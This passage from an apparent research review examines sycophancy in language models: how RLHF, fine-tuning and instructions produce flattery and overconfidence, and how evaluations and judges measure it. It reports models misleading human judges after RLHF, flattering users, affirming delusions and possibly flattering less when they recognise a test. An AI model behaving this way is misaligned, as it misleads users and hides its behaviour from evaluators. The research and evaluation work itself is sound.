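Training has a clearer effect on stated confidence. Leng and colleagues asked pairs of models, from before and after preference training, to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. The earlier models used a wide range of scores, while the later ones gave mostly high scores. In the researchers' own training runs, ordinary RLHF generally made models more accurate but made their confidence scores a worse guide to which answers were right. The amplification calculation predicts this loss of information.

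Results differ between studies. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Tian and colleagues, which found that after RLHF, the confidence that models stated in numbers became better calibrated, even though their internal probabilities became worse calibrated. These studies used different models and prompts, so a developer would need to run the comparison on its own checkpoints.

### A disputed experiment on misleading people

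If RLHF rewards whatever convinces raters, it could make a model better at persuading people of wrong answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested this on questions about long stories and on programming problems, both of which a computer can mark. The researchers recruited skilled people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF. Their main measure was how often people accepted a wrong output as correct. They calculated it only from tasks the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that a change in accuracy could not affect it.

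After RLHF, the models were more convincing but no more accurate. The researchers argued that ordinary training had caused this, although nobody had tried to train a model to mislead.

Critics who examined the code dispute that the training was ordinary. In the story task, the reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the language model's argument, but not the story. It could not determine which answer was right, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. The language model received only the beginning of each story, so it could often do little except guess and argue well. When the critics had GPT-4o check these shortened stories, it classified about 87% as lacking enough information to answer the question.

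The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full stories, replaced the language model with a newer one that could read texts that long, and changed the prompts so that the model reasoned before it answered. This time, accuracy rose from about 50% to more than 70%.

They also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains why the model could not learn to answer correctly. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which means the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts.

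The original researchers reply that they withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who supervise AI systems and often lack the time to read a long document before judging an answer about it. They add that many developers shorten their training texts. They also say they neither instructed the language model to deceive nor rewarded it for deceiving.

Both sides can be right about what they tested. The experiment supports the claim that RLHF teaches persuasion when the model can't find the answer and the judge can't check it. It is weak evidence about how often this happens in normal training, where a developer would treat the missing stories as a bug. The critics' case also has gaps, because they did not repeat the part with human judges and re-ran only one of the two versions of the story task. On the programming task, where the software cut off about a third of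 the problem descriptions, they identified possible faults but did not retrain the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that it had given too much weight to short-term preference signals in training.

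Feedback from a chatbot's own users differs from the choices of paid raters in ways that could favour flattery. The user wrote the prompt, so the conditions of Shapira and colleagues' conjecture always hold. The user also has a personal stake in the reply, so someone who shares a business plan may rate a compliment more highly than a stranger would. Users usually rate a reply before they know how well its advice worked. For example, a person can approve of an enthusiastic review of a cover letter weeks before an employer reads the letter.

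This case shows that the problem can reach a widely used product, and OpenAI's explanation fits the amplification account. But companies usually change several things in one update, and outside researchers can't retrain GPT-4o with one change removed, so the evidence for the explanation is OpenAI's informed testimony rather than an experiment.

### Other explanations

A chatbot that flatters people more than they flatter each other may not have learned to do so from raters. A model first learns from human writing, which is full of compliments, sympathy and confident assertions. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning started and concluded that earlier training stages had probably contributed.

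One of those stages is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. Staff, contractors or other AI systems may have written these. If the examples open with "Great question!", the model will learn to do the same without any rater having preferred it. Ulmer and colleagues counted expressions of certainty and doubt in four public collections of such examples. Expressions of certainty were more common in three, although many of the expressions were ambiguous.

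Instructions at the time of use can have a large effect too. A company may tell its chatbot to be warm and encouraging, or give it a description of the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph profile of the user before each of 3,298 messages designed to invite undeserved agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 percentage points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Profiles of someone else had little effect. The models' parameters didn't change, so training can't explain the increase, though it may explain why the increase was so much larger in some models than in others.

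Many developers now also use language models to judge replies and provide rewards for training. Shapira and colleagues suggest that this feedback could avoid human biases. It can also introduce new ones. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' matched pairs, three commercial models acting as judges chose the sycophantic reply about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Models can become overconfident even when their training involves no judge. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that small models became overconfident when the reward depended only on whether their answers were correct. Such a reward does not favour expressing doubt, because a wrong answer receives the same reward however confidently the model states it.

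Finally, a company that tests several versions of a model and releases the one users return to most may be selecting for agreeableness, even if none of the versions was trained on user ratings. The evidence that users prefer sycophantic replies is mixed, so this explanation needs testing as much as the others.

### Comparing checkpoints to separate the causes

A developer with access to every stage of training could tell most of these explanations apart by giving different versions of a model the same prompts and counting the moves in their replies.

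| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Before and after supervised fine-tuning | The effect of the example replies |
| Before and after RLHF | The total effect of RLHF |
| RLHF with the ordinary reward model, and with one that gives the move no bonus | The effect of rewarding the move |
| The finished model with and without persona instructions or a user profile | The effect of instructions |
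| The released version and the candidates the company rejected | The effect of choosing between products |

The third comparison best shows whether preferences favour a move. Both training runs should start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, penalty and number of steps. To build the second reward model, the developer could add matched pairs to the preference data, label the version with the move as the winner in exactly half of them, and then check on new pairs that the model no longer gives the move a bonus. If the move becomes more common only in the ordinary run, the reward for it is the cause. If it becomes equally common in both, the cause is something else in RLHF, such as a reward for longer replies, which have more room for compliments.

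To find out whether the reward model's bonus for a move came from raters, the developer would also have to compare it with the raters' choices on the same matched pairs, because Leng and colleagues' result shows that reward models can favour a feature that raters hardly ever saw.

The first comparison is difficult in practice because a model that has not been fine-tuned may not answer the prompt at all. A researcher can get answers by putting a few sample exchanges before the prompt, but if those samples are friendly, the model will copy their friendliness. Using the same plain samples for every checkpoint reduces this problem.

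Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the third comparison, but with a language model as the judge. They chose 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained two copies of a small Llama model, one with a judge that rewarded the value and one with a judge that rewarded its opposite. Some of the scoring guides, which Claude had written, explicitly penalised disagreement. The guide for supportiveness, for example, marked down replies that "challenge the user's position".

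After 1,000 training steps, the models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when the judge had rewarded the value, 37.9% when the judge was neutral, and 36.9% when it had rewarded the opposite. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values, so the reward caused it. When the researchers picked values at random instead, the differences varied in direction.

Three percentage points is far less than the jump from 30% to 96% in the idealised calculation. The gap between the two groups grew from 0.3 points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and was still widening when training stopped, so longer training might have widened it further. The judges' scores may also have depended mostly on other qualities of the replies, with only a small bonus for agreement. Measuring that bonus in matched pairs before training would show which explanation is right.

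## Building an automated evaluation that detects the moves

A developer can't run a new experiment on people for every version of a model. But software can count the moves in each version's replies, and earlier experiments can supply an estimate of what those moves do to readers. The full procedure has nine steps:

1. Gather questions with known answers and requests for advice.
2. Collect several replies to each prompt.
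3. Mark each factual reply right or wrong.
4. Have an LLM judge, a language model that replaces a human coder, mark the moves in every reply.
5. Have people mark a sample of the same replies and compare their marks with the judge's.
6. Compare how often each move appears in right and wrong replies.
7. Build matched pairs by adding a move to a reply or removing one.
8. Confirm that both versions in each pair state the same facts.
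9. Test the pairs on people, and weight each move by its measured effect.

Only steps 7 to 9 need new experiments, and a developer can reuse their results for later models until users or writing styles change noticeably.

### A worked score

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It praises the user in 560 of the right replies (80%) and 255 of the wrong ones (85%). The likelihood ratio is 80/85, or 0.94, so praise is almost no evidence about whether an answer is right. A reader who sees it should lower their confidence that the answer is right from 70% to 69%.

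Now suppose tests on people show that praise makes readers 6 percentage points more likely to agree with a reply, whether the reply is right or wrong. Because 85% of the wrong replies contain praise, praise raises agreement with them by an average of 0.85 × 6, or about 5 points. The table repeats the calculation for two other moves, using invented figures.

| Move | In right replies | In wrong replies | Ratio | Effect on agreement | Added to right replies | Added to wrong replies |
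|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 80% | 85% | 0.94 | +6 | +4.8 | +5.1 |
| Unsupportive citation | 30% | 45% | 0.67 | +4 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Hedge | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | −10 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| Total | | | | | +5.0 | +2.9 |

A developer should report both totals, because a model that hedged every reply would get a low score for wrong replies but would also discourage people from accepting right ones. In this example, the hedges are useful because the model uses them mostly when it is wrong.

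The totals assume that the effects of different moves can be added together. Sun and Wang's experiment, in which compliments made agreement seem less authentic, suggests that they sometimes can't, so common combinations need their own tests on people. The percentages are also uncertain. With 700 right replies and 300 wrong ones, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference in praise runs from about 0 to 10 points. If the human experiment estimates the effect of praise at between 2 and 10 points, praise could add between 1.7 and 8.5 points to agreement with wrong replies.

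### Choosing the prompts

The factual questions must be hard enough that the model gets some wrong, and they should cover several subjects. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) found excessive praise in 41.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies about moral reasoning but only 0.3% of those about chemistry. If a model praises people more in the subjects where it makes more mistakes, praise and error will be correlated overall even if they are unrelated within each subject. The evaluation should therefore compare right and wrong replies within each subject.

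Small changes to a prompt also affect the results. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added "What do you think?" to users' messages, the rate of excessive praise rose from 7.1% to 15.2% for GPT-5.4 and from 20.4% to 37.7% for Qwen3 30B. An evaluation whose prompts never ask for the model's opinion would miss much of this praise.

Requests for advice usually have no agreed answer, but a researcher can still test whether a model's approval depends on the facts. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures how far replies protect a user's self-image when criticism may be warranted. Its current version includes Reddit conflicts told from both sides, like Naveed and Fain's paired stories, and counts how often a model clears both people of blame.

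Cheng, Yu and colleagues also collected human replies to 3,027 requests for advice. People accepted the user's framing of the problem 60% of the time, so a model's score on this behaviour is hard to interpret without a human baseline. Accepting the framing can be reasonable, because a user who asks how to approach a difficult coworker may be describing the coworker accurately.

### Testing the product that people use

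Researchers usually send prompts through an API (application programming interface), which developers use to build a model into their own software. Most people instead use an app or website, where the company may add hidden instructions, safety filters or memory. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review which found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies had tested models mainly through APIs.

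They ran parts of ELEPHANT through the API and on the company's website in April and May 2026. They used 1,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be at fault, and 1,000 conflicts told from both sides. Each cell in the table shows the API rate, then the website rate.

| Behaviour | ChatGPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 96% → 96% | 82% → 93% | 74% → 89% | 89% → 90% |
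| Softens criticism or guidance | 75% → 92% | 33% → 64% | 39% → 61% | 40% → 46% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 63% → 93% | 45% → 60% | 63% → 59% | 62% → 63% |
| Clears both sides of blame | 20% → 45% | 22% → 38% | 11% → 21% | 82% → 43% |

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were more sycophantic overall on their websites than through their APIs. DeepSeek was less sycophantic on its website, because that version cleared both sides of blame far less often. Klem and Peters could not determine what caused the differences. Hidden instructions to be warm are one possible cause, but a company may also change several other things between its API and its website. A developer that wants to know what its users experience should test the finished product.

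Collecting one reply per prompt is enough to compare models reasonably well, but not to show reliably how a model treats a particular prompt. Klem and Peters submitted every prompt to each website three times and scored each reply on three behaviours: validation, softening and framing. The averages hardly changed between runs, but a website's three replies to a prompt all received the same score for a given behaviour in only 76% of cases.

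### Checking the judge

The first three rows of that table also depend on GPT-4o's judgments of the replies. When Cheng, Yu and colleagues validated GPT-4o as a judge on 750 examples, its agreement (kappa) with the majority of three human annotators was at least 0.65 for every behaviour. Klem and Peters repeated the check with two new annotators on replies from newer models. Kappa was between 0.29 and 0.38, even when they counted only replies on which the two annotators agreed.

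The judge was most prone to false positives on framing. Klem and Peters's agreement figures imply that both people marked 25 replies as accepting the user's framing, and the judge marked 19 of these. It also marked 24 of the 58 replies that neither person marked. These error rates are high enough to matter, but they may not apply to all replies, because the sample is small and Klem and Peters chose it to cover the range of the judge's scores.

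A poor judge can also make an informative move look uninformative. Suppose a move actually appears in 20% of right replies and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.33. A judge that detects the move in 76% of the replies that contain it, and wrongly reports it in 41% of those that don't, would report it in 48% of right replies and 62% of wrong ones, a ratio of 0.77. A researcher who finds a ratio near 1 should check how often the judge is wrong before concluding that the move carries no information.

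If the judge's error rates were the same on the API and the website, its errors would shrink the measured differences between the two. The errors could create a difference if the rates were unequal, for example because website replies were longer and the judge marked long replies more readily. The last row of the table is safer evidence because it needs no judge. Klem and Peters told the models to answer only with a verdict and counted how often the models cleared both sides.

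An LLM judge can also be swayed by the moves it is supposed to detect. In the matched pairs that Bharadwaj and colleagues built, commercial models chose the flattering reply far more often than people did. Judges may favour replies from their own company's models too. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used Claude, Gemini and GPT models to judge replies from 14 models, and the Gemini judge detected less bias towards a company's own products in Gemini replies than the other two did. Using judges from different companies reveals such a bias, but it doesn't help if all of the judges favour flattering replies.

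Researchers can test whether flattery biases a judge of correctness by giving it pairs of replies that state the same facts, with only one reply in each pair opening with a compliment. The judge should give both the same mark. If it marks 78% of the plain versions and 84% of the flattering ones as correct, the 6-point difference is its bias, which would lead researchers to underestimate how often flattery accompanies mistakes. Researchers should avoid this problem wherever they can by automatically comparing answers with an answer key.

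### Counting praise and asking whether the user earned it

Judges do better when they answer narrow questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues built a measure called SYPR, in which a language model first marks whether each sentence of a reply praises the user, how strongly, and whether it praises the person, their effort or the result. Adding up the strengths gives the amount of observed praise.

SYPR then estimates how much praise was warranted:

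warranted praise = α × σ(β₀ + β₁ × (quality of the contribution − quality expected of this user))

Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, so warranted praise increases when someone exceeds expectations but never passes α. For example, a five-year-old who solves a simple sum deserves more praise than an engineer who solves the same one. The researchers fitted α and the two β values, separately for each kind of praise, to human judgements of whether a reply's praise was excessive. Excess praise is the observed amount minus the warranted amount, or zero if the result is negative.

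They compared SYPR with other measures by AUC, which here is the probability that a measure scores a randomly chosen excessive reply higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one.

| Measure | AUC against the researchers' labels | AUC against two teachers' labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, asked to judge the whole reply | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Measures from ELEPHANT | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Observed praise only | 0.85 | 0.76 |
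| SYPR | 0.92 | 0.84 |

The teachers had not seen the researchers' guidelines, so their column is the fairer test. Counting praise sentence by sentence worked better than asking for an overall verdict, and adjusting for how much praise the user had earned helped further. ELEPHANT was not designed to measure praise, so its lower score here doesn't make it a bad test of other behaviours.

Models didn't vary their praise enough with how much was warranted. Vennemeyer and colleagues sorted GPT-5.4's replies into ten groups by the amount of praise warranted. Between the lowest and highest groups, the average amount warranted rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but the average amount given rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The size of the range for warranted praise depends on the fitted formula, but the pattern was the same for all four models tested. Most of the excess praise was for users' answers and ideas,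 often for being insightful or nuanced, rather than for the users themselves.

To use SYPR, a developer has to decide how much praise people deserve, which varies between cultures and settings. The two teachers agreed only moderately (kappa 0.58). SYPR also requires an estimate of the user's ability, which an evaluator often lacks in an ordinary conversation. Without one, a developer could use the quality of the contribution alone, which gave an AUC of 0.86 against the researchers' labels.

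Because SYPR adds up praise across sentences, a reply can score higher just by being longer. If each sentence has a 10% chance of containing praise, the chance that a reply contains any is 41% for five sentences and 88% for 20, even though the model's habits are the same. Total praise better measures how much the reader sees, while praise per 100 words better measures the model's habits. If right and wrong replies differ in length, researchers should compare replies of similar length before calculating the ratio.

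### Making pairs without changing the facts

To build a matched pair, a researcher can have a language model add a move to a plain reply or remove one from an ordinary reply. The model may also tidy the argument, drop a warning or correct a mistake, so a separate checker that isn't told which version is which should list the factual claims in each. The researcher should compare the lists, have people check a sample of the pairs, and discard any pair whose claims differ.

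For example, removing "Great question!" from "Great question! Reheat the rice until it steams" doesn't change the advice. But removing "usually" from "Reheated rice is usually safe" changes both the claim and the reply's stated reliability, because the original allowed exceptions. An experiment on hedging should therefore vary only phrases like "I'm not sure, but", as Kim and colleagues did, and record how often the answers that follow are right. Matched pairs don't work for agreement, because agreement is itself a claim.

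### What the published tests count

DarkBench uses 660 prompts to test for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Two of them, telling users what they want to hear and cultivating a friendship with them, overlap with the moves in this catalogue. The others are favouring the company's own products, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing the meaning of a text while summarising or rephrasing it. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke these behaviours, so the scores measure what a model does when provoked, not how often users encounter the behaviours. The published results cover models from 2023 and 2024, so they don't describe current chatbots.

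Like ELEPHANT, DarkBench collects only one reply to each prompt, so it can't detect a model that corrects the user at first but gives in on the third objection, or one that becomes more affectionate as a conversation continues. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that can detect such changes. One language model plays the user in hundreds of five-turn conversations with the model being tested. Three LLM judges then mark human-like behaviours in the replies, while first-person pronouns are simply counted. The results show when a behaviour first appears.

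| Test | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| ELEPHANT | Validation, softened criticism, acceptance of framing, and approval of both sides | Mirroring, confident wording, and changes over a conversation |
| SYPR | Praise beyond what the user earned | Agreement and sympathy that contain no praise |
| DarkBench | Six manipulative behaviours under provocation | Everyday frequency, and changes over a conversation |
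| *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* | Human-like behaviour over five turns | Whether the answers are right |

None of these tests reports how often a move appears in right replies compared with wrong ones, or measures whether the behaviours make people accept wrong answers. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, criticise sycophancy research more broadly for not evaluating how people perceive the replies. Some newer work does, including *The Social Sycophancy Scale* and Yu and Rau's six-item scale, but measuring perception doesn't show whether people's beliefs changed.

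Developers run their own sycophancy tests, but outsiders can compare the results with published benchmarks only if they know the prompts, the judge's instructions and the product version. Without these details, outsiders can't explain why ELEPHANT still found GPT-5 sycophantic after OpenAI reported improvements.

### Guessing and sounding sure

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures something these tests leave out, which is whether a model answers when it doesn't know. It asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions the model failed to get right on which it gave a wrong answer:

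hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026, the rate varied enormously among leading models. It was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. For OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort it was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' November 2026 post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*

A model can have a high rate while giving few wrong answers. Suppose one model gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4, while another gets 40 right, gets 6 wrong and declines 54. Each has given six wrong answers, but the first model's rate is 60% (6 of the 10 questions it didn't get right) and the second's is 10% (6 of 60).

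*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test whose main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected gain from answering is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. That is positive only when p is above 50%, so declining gives a better expected score whenever the model is more likely to be wrong than right. The paper penalises wrong guesses because a test that counted only right answers would never favour declining.

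The hallucination rate can't show whether a model's tone makes readers trust it more than they should, because it doesn't measure how sure the model sounds. "I'm not certain, but I think it was 1987" counts as a wrong answer if the year was 1988, even though the reader was warned. A model that seldom guesses could still state its few wrong answers as firmly as its right ones.

Artificial Analysis has a separate test of style, AA-PersonalityBench, which has judges rate 30 personality traits and measures 21 features of how models communicate. A researcher could learn more by marking style and correctness in the same replies. For every answer a model attempts, a judge would record whether the wording was hedged, plain or emphatic, and the answer key would show whether the answer was right. The researcher could then compute the likelihood ratio from those two labels alone.

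AA-Omniscience also shows how to check whether models have memorised a test. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the benchmark's questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets were almost perfectly correlated, and the average difference was only 0.2 points. The Reddit posts in ELEPHANT and the votes on them are public, so a model may have learned some of the community's verdicts during training.

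### Models that recognise a test

A model could also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness. This makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that the model flatters people less during tests, although it doesn't show that this happens.

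An evaluation could greatly understate flattery if the model detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model flatters users in 30% of replies when it classifies a conversation as real and 10% when it classifies it as a test. If it detects 70% of the test prompts, the evaluation will report flattery in 16% of replies. Real users will be flattered almost twice as often, because the model rarely misclassifies their messages as tests.

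Benchmark prompts are often easy for a model to recognise. Few real users describe a family quarrel and then demand a one-word verdict without explanation. A developer can make its prompts more realistic by adapting real messages with users' permission, keeping the typing errors and irrelevant details. It can also compare the rate of each move in the test with the rate in a sample of real conversations on similar subjects. If the test rate is much lower, the model may have recognised the test, though the users or their questions may also differ.

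The developer can also ask the model whether each prompt looks like a test, then compare its replies to the prompts it calls realistic with its replies to the rest. This comparison gives imperfect evidence because the model may recognise a test without reporting it, and because the realistic prompts may differ from the others in other ways.

### Can models stand in for users?

Language models can replace the people who would normally write the user's side of a conversation, or the readers whose beliefs the researcher wants to measure.

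Simulated users are already useful for writing messages because they can hold thousands of conversations and raise the same objection at the same point in each. But they may write more clearly, give in sooner or ask for more explanation than people do. The multi-turn test of human-like behaviour also included a study in which 1,101 people talked to either a more or a less human-like system. The study checked whether the behaviours the judges counted matched how human the system seemed to people, but not whether people believed it.

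The case for simulated readers is weaker. In the most relevant experiment, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (*Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, 2025) had two copies of a model make small talk for three turns each. One copy then argued against the other's answer to a question such as whether the Moon has an atmosphere. The argument for each question was the same whatever had come before it. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 on 434 contentious questions.

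Small talk made the listening model change its answers more often, by about 16 to 18 percentage points averaged over the three models. On another set of questions, which asked the models to compare politicians, the increase was 5 to 10 points. This resembles unearned trust, because the conversation had nothing to do with the question. An LLM judge that reads a friendly conversation before checking its facts could be swayed in the same way.

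However, persuasion on the contentious questions rose by 16.8 points when the persuading model was told to offer compliments and by 17.4 when it was given no instructions about how to build rapport, so compliments added nothing detectable to ordinary small talk. The study also had no neutral conversation of the same length for comparison, so any earlier exchange might have made the models easier to persuade. Because Buyl and colleagues recorded only whether an answer changed, their results can't show whether the models became worse at distinguishing good arguments from bad ones.

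The models also varied greatly, changing between 36% and 78% of their answers to the contentious questions without any small talk, so they can't all be good substitutes for the same group of people. Across the different ways of building rapport, correlations between the models' answers to a trust questionnaire and persuasion ranged from −0.34 to 0.13, so the questionnaire couldn't have identified the most persuadable model. People's stated trust can also be a poor guide to their behaviour, but that similarity doesn't mean that the same moves influence people and models.

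Another approach is to look for signs of trust inside a model. Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, gave three small models 1,400 personal accounts of buying and using products. Human readers had rated the accounts for trustworthiness. The researchers then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the human rating from the activity of one attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of a text. The best probes were right 62% to 67% of the time.

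Even those figures are probably too high. Each model has roughly 800 to 1,000 attention heads, and the researchers tested every probe on about 280 accounts. If half of the accounts were trustworthy and no head contained any information, the best probe could still score nearly 60% by chance. Two of the models clearly beat that, and the third is borderline. People also wrote all of the accounts, so the probes may not work on a chatbot's replies. And a model can contain information about which texts people trust without responding to those texts as people do.

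Researchers can check simulated readers against experiments with known results. The simulated readers should agree less with answers that open with "I'm not sure, but", as Kim and colleagues' participants did. They should find emphatic wording no more persuasive than plain statements, as Wu and colleagues' participants did. They should also accept hints from a consistently wrong adviser less often once they receive feedback. The model's training data may include reports of these experiments, so the check should include some unpublished ones. Simulated readers that pass could help researchers choose which moves to test next, but the weights in the final score should still come from people.

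## Changing the model and checking the result

If an evaluation finds that a model often flatters its users and agrees with them when they are wrong, the developer has to decide which moves to remove. Removing all of them would be a mistake, because a model that never agreed with its users would be wrong whenever they were right.

The right change to each move depends on what the model claims by making it. When the model cites a source that doesn't support its answer, it makes a false claim about the source, so it should leave the citation out. Praise and endorsement are claims about the user's work or plans, so the model should make them only when they are true. Confident wording is a claim about the answer and should match the model's measured confidence.

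Sympathy, reflection and a friendly tone imply little about the answer, and many people value them. A developer could keep them if they don't make wrong answers more believable and training a model to use them doesn't make it wrong more often.

### What happened when researchers trained models to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth training makes models less accurate. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o make each one warmer without changing its meaning. The warmer replies had more empathy, validation, informal wording and words like "we". The researchers then fine-tuned five models (GPT-4o, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and two sizes of Llama) to imitate them.

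They tested the models before and after warmth training on 500 questions each about trivia, common misconceptions and medicine, and on 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and disinformation. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia.

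The average increase was 7.4 points, and the odds of a wrong answer were about 1.5 times as high. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, but that range can apply only to the worse-affected models and conditions.

The researchers also added a personal remark to each question, such as one saying the user felt down. The warm models' extra mistakes increased when the remark expressed sadness.

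| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| Any remark about the user's relationship with the model | 6.6 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |

In another comparison, users stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. With neither a belief nor an emotion, the gap was 6.8 points. So warmth training made the models less accurate in general, and the effect was larger when the right answer contradicted the user.

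### Why warmth was probably responsible

Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower, so the fine-tuning process itself is unlikely to have caused the warm models' mistakes.

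The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only the standard tests would have missed most of the damage. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

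Finally, the researchers instructed three models to be warm instead of training them to be. Accuracy also fell, though by less and not as consistently as after training. It fell most when users stated false beliefs, by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for the larger Llama.

These results show that changing a model's style can unintentionally change its accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they write warmly, so a model that learns one habit may learn the other. But the rewriting may also have softened some facts without the researchers noticing, since they compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals. The training also added empathy, informality and validation together, so it's unclear which of them caused the harm. Validation is an obvious candidate, and a developer could test this by training on each move separately.

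The study is also limited evidence about commercial chatbots. Large companies use more elaborate training, which may reward correct answers directly. Messages that combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question may be rare. But Ibrahim and colleagues expect many makers of companion apps to use simple fine-tuning like theirs, perhaps on more emotional conversations.

The experiment didn't measure over-reliance, because nobody in it had to decide whether to believe the answers. But if users correctly gave the original model an 80% chance of being right, and didn't lower that estimate after its accuracy fell by 7.4 points, they would overestimate it by 7.4 points. The increase in trust that Kadambi and colleagues found from warmth would add to that.

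### Fixing the model with instructions

A new instruction is the easiest remedy to apply because it requires no training, but its effect may not last. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) describes a small test in which simulated users made delusional claims to several models, mostly Claude Haiku 5.5. Telling a model to "be honest" on the fourth turn produced clear disagreement, but within a few turns it was affirming the claims again. The same models criticised the claims correctly when they saw them outside the conversation, so they didn't lack the knowledge. Luthra suspects that a model's earlier affirming replies influence its later ones, but hasn't tested this.

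In *Lost in Delusion*, a much larger simulation, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) found that the content of the instruction matters. They generated 4,200 conversations between six models and simulated users whose distress grew over 16 turns until they mentioned harming themselves or others. Each conversation had one version in which the user was only distressed and another in which the user also held a delusional belief.

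With no special instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 confirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of turns. The larger Llama did so in 41%, and the three smallest models in 53% to 61%.

Having the models assess the user's distress before replying made replies safer when the user was only distressed, but not when the user was also delusional. The approach that worked had the model check for delusional beliefs, write advice on how to respond, and then reply with both in its prompt. The models still urged delusional users to seek help less often than they urged other distressed users. The most vulnerable models were also unreliable at recognising delusions, and the extra step makes every reply slower and more expensive.

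A developer can also hide information that leads a model to agree with the user. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 60 disputes between two people, with both accounts always in the prompt. The researchers let a model ask a fresh copy of itself the question without revealing which person was the user. This brought its decisions into line with those of a model that hadn't been told. The method suits disputes well, but it is harder to use when someone asks about their own life, because the advice may depend on the personal details that are removed.

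*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) takes the opposite approach by having the model state what it assumes about the user. These assumptions were linked to how sycophantic the model's next reply was, and the researchers used them to reduce sycophancy. In real transcripts from people who had suffered severe psychological harm, the assumptions expected to increase sycophancy grew stronger as conversations with GPT-4o and Gemini went on. Developers could therefore monitor these assumptions for early signs of trouble.

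### Fixing the training

Training can make a lasting change, but only if the new signal is accurate. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra matched pairs to stop them from favouring flattery, jargon and three other features. Their average disagreement with human choices fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the problem remained.

Another option is to subtract a fixed amount from the score of any reply that contains the move, but the amount has to be precise. In the idealised calculation used earlier for compliments, with a bonus of 0.4 points and a penalty strength of 0.1, subtracting exactly 0.4 points keeps the share of replies with a compliment at its original 30%. Subtracting 0.3 lets the share rise to 54%, and subtracting 0.5 cuts it to 14%.

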